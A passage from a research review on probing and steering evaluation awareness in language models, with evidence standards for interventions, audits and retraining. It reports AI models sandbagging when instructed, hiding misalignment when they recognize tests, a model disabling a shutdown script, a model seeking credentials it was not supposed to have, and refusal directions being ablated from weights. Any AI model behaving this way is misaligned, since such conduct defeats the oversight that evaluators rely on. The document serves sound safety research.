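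The same direction did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation stayed below 0.19. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because the models so rarely mentioned tests. If a share $p$ of responses mentions one, even a perfect predictor has a rank correlation of only about

$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

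Qwen3-32B mentioned tests in 5.3 percent of its responses ($p$), so a perfect probe would have scored about 0.39. The actual probe scored 0.188, compared with 0.134 for random directions. For the model that mentioned tests least, in 0.17 percent of responses, a perfect probe would have scored about 0.07. But in four of the six models, the probe did no better than random directions, so its relation to what the models write is weak at best.

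### What steering evaluation awareness changed

Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models toward the evaluation side. The average score for how clearly a response expressed awareness of a test, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by at most 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B, the effects were irregular and some responses were empty. The strongest steering vectors were as long as a typical activation. Steering the other way could hardly lower the score, which was already near zero. Steering toward the evaluation side can therefore make some models talk about tests, but this doesn't show that it makes them behave as if they were being tested.

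Singh and Chaudhary used 200 prompts that six smaller models had confidently classified as evaluations. Steering away from evaluation changed the classification to ordinary use in 27.0 percent of cases on average, compared with 48.2 percent for editing the prompts and 70.5 percent for doing both. Because every prompt started out classified as an evaluation, steering that made the models answer at random would have changed about half of the classifications. To support a claim of control, the test also needs steering along random directions and prompts that the models initially classify as ordinary use.

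Steering has been less successful at changing behavior that matters for safety. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, an instruction to underperform lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Steering along the probes' directions recovered less than 5 percent of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 percent. The steering may have been too weak, since the study scaled the directions to a standard length and multiplied them by at most 1.

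Sparse-autoencoder features did better, recovering up to 25 percent. But one of the unrelated control features, for Japanese emoticons and cutesy text, recovered 21.8 percent. Because this control did nearly as well, the best result is little evidence that the model was underperforming because it recognized a test; almost any disturbance to the instruction might have helped.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to create a better label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on fictional documents about models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. None of their methods, including ten linear probes, reliably predicted from earlier activations whether the symbol would appear.

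One of the probe directions nevertheless affected how often the symbol appeared. Steering toward ordinary use lowered its frequency from 98.2 to 76.0 percent, and steering toward evaluation raised it from 4.4 to 23.6 percent. These figures may somewhat overstate the effect because the researchers used the same trials to choose their settings.

The symbol is also ambiguous, because it seems mainly to track exam questions unless the prompt describes the interaction as an evaluation. When the prompt told the model only that it belonged to the fictional family, the symbol appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to the exam-style questions of the MMLU benchmark but in only 5.0 percent of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. The HarmBench figure rose to 94.3 percent when the prompt also described the interaction as an evaluation. Training may have encouraged the association with exam questions,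 since Donnelly and colleagues kept benchmark examples with the symbol and ordinary chats without it.

Across these studies, the difference between test-like and ordinary prompts can be decoded in many open models, from about 1 to 70 billion parameters. The evidence for control is strongest for what models write about tests. Nayan and colleagues report that steering at several layers changed performance on three tasks while random directions did not, but their work on internal representations focused on two Gemma models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. In the wider set of models, only 1 of 15 correlations between their measures of awareness was significant, so success on one measure is weak evidence of success on the others.

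### Whether awareness changes safety behavior

Evaluation awareness may affect behavior less than people fear. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests, 13.2 percent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 percent when it said the situation was real. Both framings may have made the models more cautious by drawing attention to the stakes.

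Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, examined why suppressing evaluation awareness can make a model refuse less. They looked for neurons in the MLP layers whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. They then fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average value from the rest of the reasoning. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3, 12.6 to 51.8 percent of responses had mentioned a test before the intervention, and at most 1.4 percent did afterward. Fixing random neurons had little effect. This is good evidence that the models use the chosen neurons when they write about being tested.

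It is harder to tell whether the intervention removed unspoken awareness. A probe with an AUROC of 0.814 measured this awareness in QwQ-32B. When the intervention fixed 30,000 neurons, the probe's score fell by 1.98 before the model began its reasoning, but fixing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the drop might therefore have come from the general disturbance of fixing that many neurons.

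QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the intervention, even in responses that would not have mentioned a test anyway. Feng and colleagues estimate that the loss of written remarks about tests explains only 4 to 10 percent of the decrease. They suspected that the neurons also contributed directly to refusal, so they repeated the intervention but stopped it from changing the MLP layers' output along a refusal direction. The model still rarely mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals returned, so that share of the decrease had come from weakening refusal itself.

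A steering vector for evaluation awareness can have the same flaw. Suppose researchers subtract such a vector to learn how a model would behave outside a test, and the model begins to comply with harmful requests. They might conclude that it had been refusing only because it thought it was being tested, when in fact they had ablated part of its refusal direction. They can guard against this by removing the vector's component along the refusal direction and repeating the experiment.

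## How much evidence each use of an intervention needs

If researchers exploring a model mistake part of its refusal direction for evaluation awareness, they lose some time. If a company makes the same mistake while deciding whether to release the model, it may misjudge how dangerous the model is. The evidence an intervention needs therefore depends on what people will do with the result. There is no agreed standard, but the failures in published experiments suggest the following requirements for four uses, ordered from the cheapest errors to the most expensive:

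| Use | Must pass | May be missing | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory experiment | A check that the intervention changed the activations as planned | A strong probe score, tests for side effects, evidence that the model uses the direction | The time limit arrives with no effect larger than that of control directions |
| Published claim about mechanism | A swap, or an ablation with a refit check; controls fitted to shuffled labels; one final test on new data with frozen settings | A dose without side effects, results on other models | Controls reproduce most of the effect, or it disappears on the new data |
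| Steering during a safety evaluation | Steering controls on the model version under evaluation; a check that the direction doesn't act on the measured behavior by another route | Proof that the model normally uses the direction | Control directions change the safety score as much, or the text breaks down |
| Lasting change to a deployed model | Evidence of control on inputs like those in real use; limits on side effects; a comparison with prompting and fine-tuning; a way to undo the change | A full account of the mechanism, if the developer can detect and reverse failures | Tests can't rule out unacceptable harm, or a simpler method works as well |

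The same result can justify one use of an intervention but not another. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied cases in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct math solution. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting a single direction at the position of the sign corrected 13 of 14 new cases in which the model had wrongly written a minus during integration by parts. Random directions and interventions at other layers had no effect. This is good evidence that the direction affects which sign the model writes, although with 14 cases the true success rate could be as low as 66 percent. Subtracting the direction permanently would still be a bad change, because it also turned correct minus signs into wrong plus signs. It left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged, so it makes the model favor plus signs and doesn't detect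 errors.

### From a test result to a probability

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often directions from weak probes turn out to be causal. Suppose that 20 of every 100 candidate directions really do affect the behavior through the concept they are named after. A test with 80 percent power detects 16 of these 20. If its false-positive rate is 5 percent, it also passes 4 of the other 80. Of the 20 directions that pass, 16 are causal, so passing raises the probability from 20 to 80 percent. For a prior probability $\pi$, power $1-\beta$ and false-positive rate $\alpha$, the formula is

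$$P(\text{causal} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta) + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

Without proper controls, the false-positive rate might be 30 percent. The test would then pass 24 of the 80 directions that aren't causal, and a pass would raise the probability that a direction is causal to only 16 in 40, or 40 percent.

An experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how a weak control can miss a problem with a result. The prompts told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, which made them choose it far more often. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models drew on this cue when explaining their answers. In one model, a direction that encoded the cue with an R² of 0.95 had a clearly larger effect than a matched random direction in all three runs. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent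 of the effect, a problem that the random direction alone would not have revealed. A scrambled-label direction can retain part of the real one, so some of the shared effect may still come from the cue.

A second independent test with the same power and a 5 percent false-positive rate would pass, on average, 12.8 of the 16 causal directions and 0.2 of the 4 false positives. Passing both tests therefore raises the probability that a direction is causal to about 98 percent.

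Two tests are rarely independent if they share data or a direction. Suppose a direction for "giving in" actually detects one type of objection. It could pass both a steering test and an ablation test for the same wrong reason, and reusing the same questions would repeat any chance result from that sample. If half of the false positives from the first test also pass the second, the probability rises only from 80 to 86 percent. Researchers can make the second test more independent by using new prompts, estimating the direction again from separate data and grading the answers differently.

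Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. If a team tries up to five independent settings and stops when one passes, nearly all of the 20 causal directions will pass, but so will about 18 of the other 80. The probability that a passing direction is causal is then only a little over one half.

A failed test is informative only if the test had enough power. With 80 percent power, a failure lowers the probability that the hypothesis is true from 20 to 5 percent. An imprecise direction from a weak probe might reduce the test's power to 30 percent, and a failure would then lower the probability only to 16 percent.

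The stakes determine how likely a direction must be to work as believed before it is worth acting on. If acting does $B$ good when the direction works as believed and $C$ harm when it doesn't, it does more good than harm on average when the probability exceeds $C/(B+C)$. The threshold is 9 percent for an experiment that loses an afternoon if it fails and has a net gain worth ten afternoons if it succeeds. It is 90 percent for a change to a deployed model that would do nine times as much harm if wrong as good if right. A probe's score affects only the starting probability, so no single cutoff, such as the capitulation study's AUROC of 0.70, is enough to decide all four uses.

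### Stopping rules written in advance

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, settings and pass marks before collecting the data that will test them. It prevents researchers from changing the test until something passes. Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases to choose their layers, directions and pass marks, froze these choices, then ran the causal tests on 2,253 new cases. They reported that 23 of the 29 preregistered checks passed and described the six that failed.

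A good plan also says what will happen after a failure. For *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers archived a digital fingerprint of their criteria, so that anyone could detect later changes, and wrote down what they would conclude from each possible outcome. All three checks in the first stage failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that its researchers stopped twice because their plans required it, though they would have preferred not to.

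Eftekharizadeh allows revisions on development data but analyzes each final test set only once. If the final test fails, Eftekharizadeh concludes that the effect is "not established", which leaves open whether the model uses the concept in some other way. If researchers kept changing the method and retesting on the same data until it succeeded, that success would be weak evidence.

Preregistration can lock in a bad rule. Aamir and Bin Adil's preregistered rule required every attention head to beat a threshold calculated from the mean and standard deviation of its own scores on shuffled labels. The best head in Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.840, above the 0.821 needed to account for searching 784 heads. But it failed its own threshold of 0.924, which a few extreme shuffled-label scores had raised. The researchers kept the failure as their main result and also reported the result under the better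 rule.

A spending limit is a riskier stopping rule because it can cancel or postpone the test most likely to refute a hypothesis. In the same study, the limit postponed such a test, the ablation of Qwen2.5-14B. Researchers should decide beforehand which experiments to drop first if the money runs out.

### Whether a mechanism is needed

Barez and colleagues call a component necessary if the behavior disappears without it, and sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active. Both tests should be required because either one alone leaves a gap. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful swap identifies one way to change the output, but other components might do the same, and the model might not depend on the one that was swapped. They endorse testing in both directions before calling something the mechanism for a behavior.

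The best objection to requiring both necessity and sufficiency tests is that a real cause can fail a necessity test if other components can produce the same effect. Phi-4 seems to have this redundancy. Agarwal and colleagues found that it writes signs at the same late stage as other models but does so across about 15 layers, and their intervention corrected almost none of its errors. Strict sufficiency is also hard to satisfy, since a single direction can't produce an answer without the rest of the network. Requiring both tests is reasonable for a claim to have found *the* mechanism, but one well-controlled test can support the claim that a direction contributes to a behavior.

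Passing both tests still leaves assumptions to defend. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, explain why the experiment supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say what would change if it were false. One assumption behind an ablation is that it removed the concept, which a refit check can test. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in a larger sample of 30 papers, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed one in the main text.

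Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team puts less weight on understanding mechanisms. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explains why it stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now judges its methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. Its main example is Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognizing them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the model showed misaligned behavior about 8 percent of the time. They didn't need to fully understand the mechanism, and sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering.

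A user may only need to know that an intervention works reliably on new cases and has acceptable side effects. Medicine offers some support for this view, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces inflammation.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task tells us about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail in use. The DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that when methods must compete on a metric, work that produces understanding without improving the metric tends not to survive.

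The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the DeepMind team counts a correct prediction from a proposed mechanism as success on a proxy task. The disagreement matters most in evaluations for deception, because held-out tests are good evidence about real use if the model behaves the same way in both, and there that is in doubt. For a change in writing style, held-out behavior is probably enough evidence.

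A third position is that a weak probe alone justifies a quick experiment. This fits the DeepMind team's advice to try simple methods first, such as prompting, steering and probing, and to aim to learn within two weeks whether an approach shows promise. The 9 percent threshold above also supports this position, since even a doubtful direction may justify an afternoon's work.

However, experiments that take little effort are easy to repeat until one succeeds, and researchers learn little from failures along an imprecise direction. An easier method may also answer the question. The DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always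 complied, so they didn't need to steer it.

### Steering in a safety evaluation

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes steering an early version of the model during simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior. The researchers suppressed three vectors, one each for recognizing a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They set the steering strength to a tenth of the typical activation length, roughly the most they could use without producing odd text. As controls, they suppressed vectors from sentence pairs unrelated to these concepts, such as a sentence about a train arriving and another about a train leaving.

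Suppressing the awareness vectors reduced the model's remarks about being tested and moderately increased misaligned behavior. The largest increase was in cooperation with misuse. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

The model may have been refusing to help with misuse partly because it recognized the tests, or the vectors may have weakened refusal directly, as the neurons in Feng and colleagues' experiment did. Comparing the awareness vectors with unrelated vectors can't distinguish these explanations, but removing the refusal component from the awareness vectors could.

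Steering is better at uncovering problems than at ruling them out. If a steered model misbehaves, investigators can read the transcript and look for the same behavior without steering. But a steered model that behaves well may still have recognized the test, because the vector may have removed only part of its awareness. Evaluators should therefore report steered and unsteered results together. They will probably need steering or similar methods for some time. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a later model, reports that rates of evaluation awareness are still significant and that the model doesn't always put this awareness into words.

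Amplifying a feature for bad behavior can also give false reassurance. In one transcript, Anthropic found Mythos Preview searching a computer's memory for credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" strongly reduced this behavior, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. Suppressing the feature also reduced it, but then the model pursued the task by ordinary means. An evaluator who only amplified the feature might have concluded that the model was unlikely to search for credentials.

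### Audit verdicts

An audit should end by stating what the evidence supports, which a plain pass or fail can't convey. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proposes an audit for probes that trigger alarms. Its steps run from defining the claim to setting an alarm threshold and checking it on new data. The audit labels each claim by the last step it passes, so a claim supported by a high AUROC alone gets only an early label.

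Many published probe results would not meet the standard for uses that need more evidence. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) notes that probes for strategic deception have reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in work that reported neither a comparison with a text-only classifier nor a random-direction control.

For interventions, a useful set of verdicts would separate failed experiments from negative results, and control from use:

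| Verdict | Evidence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Not decodable | The probe does no better than chance on an adequate sample | A search for other layers or directions |
| Explained by the text | A classifier without activations does as well as the probe | Use as a text classifier, with no claim about the model |
| Test invalid | The intervention didn't take effect, the sample was too small or the graders disagreed | No causal conclusion |
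| No specific effect found | A valid intervention did no more than its controls | A null result for those doses, layers and prompts |
| Controllable | Steering beat its controls on new prompts | Further testing for practical use |
| Used by the model | A swap, or an ablation with a refit check, beat its controls | A claim about mechanism |
| Approved for a stated use | The intervention met limits on benefit and harm that the auditors set in advance | That use, on that version of the model |

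Intervening on a direction can control a model's behavior even if the model doesn't use that direction itself, and the reverse is also possible, so auditors should report separate verdicts on control and use. Each verdict should name the model version, layer, intervention strength and type of prompt it covers. If evidence is missing, the direction should get the weaker verdict. This will sometimes delay a useful intervention, which is a minor drawback in a safety evaluation, but missing evidence is a poor reason to forbid an experiment that takes little time or compute.

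### Lasting changes and retraining

Before approving a permanent intervention, a developer should compare it with ordinary training, which may work better even when the intervention helps and does no visible harm. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested both as ways of making a model base its answers on a supplied text. At the largest dose that met the limits on side effects, steering raised the model's success rate from 46.7 to 56.9 percent without making any item worse. A prompt did about as well, and training on pairs of better and worse answers reached 75.9 percent.

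Ruling out a rare harm takes many tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that a serious failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, a developer needs about 3,000 independent cases with no such failure.

Even then, approval should end when the model is retrained, because training can change what a direction does. While studying misaligned actions in Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that individual features' effects on behavior often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so it couldn't explain changes in behavior just by measuring which features had become more or less active. After retraining, a probe might detect a concept as well as before even though later layers respond to it differently.

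*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning can adjust a mechanism the model already has, so a direction tested before fine-tuning may act on a differently adjusted mechanism afterward. The researchers averaged the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the original on prompts with no misleading cue. Adding this average difference to the original model at one layer raised the rate at which it gave in to misleading cues from 18 to 87 percent, while adding a random direction had no effect.

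Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested permanent interventions directly. They built the ablation of a refusal direction $d$ into five models by editing the weight matrices $W$ that write to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - dd^\top W$$

Researchers removed a direction from models' internal representations, though in some models they removed only part of it. The edits lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 percent. The rate rose to 61 percent after the researchers fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary instruction data, even though only about 0.1 percent of the examples were refusals. After a different kind of training, which used a model that scores responses, the rate was 7 percent. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the comparison doesn't show that one is safer.

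Much of the refusal behavior had returned, but training had restored on average only 0.4 percent of what the edits had removed from the weights. The models had learned another way to refuse. A developer who checked only that the edit was still in place would have thought the intervention still worked.

Retesting therefore has to measure behavior. After any retraining, the developer should:

1. Run the original behavioral tests again, with the same pass marks and some new prompts.
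2. Steer along the old direction and along control directions, and compare their effects with those from before.
3. Estimate the direction again from the new model's activations and measure its cosine with the old one.
4. Repeat the tests for side effects, including those that the old model passed easily.
5. Switch the intervention off if it fails, and test any replacement direction from the beginning.
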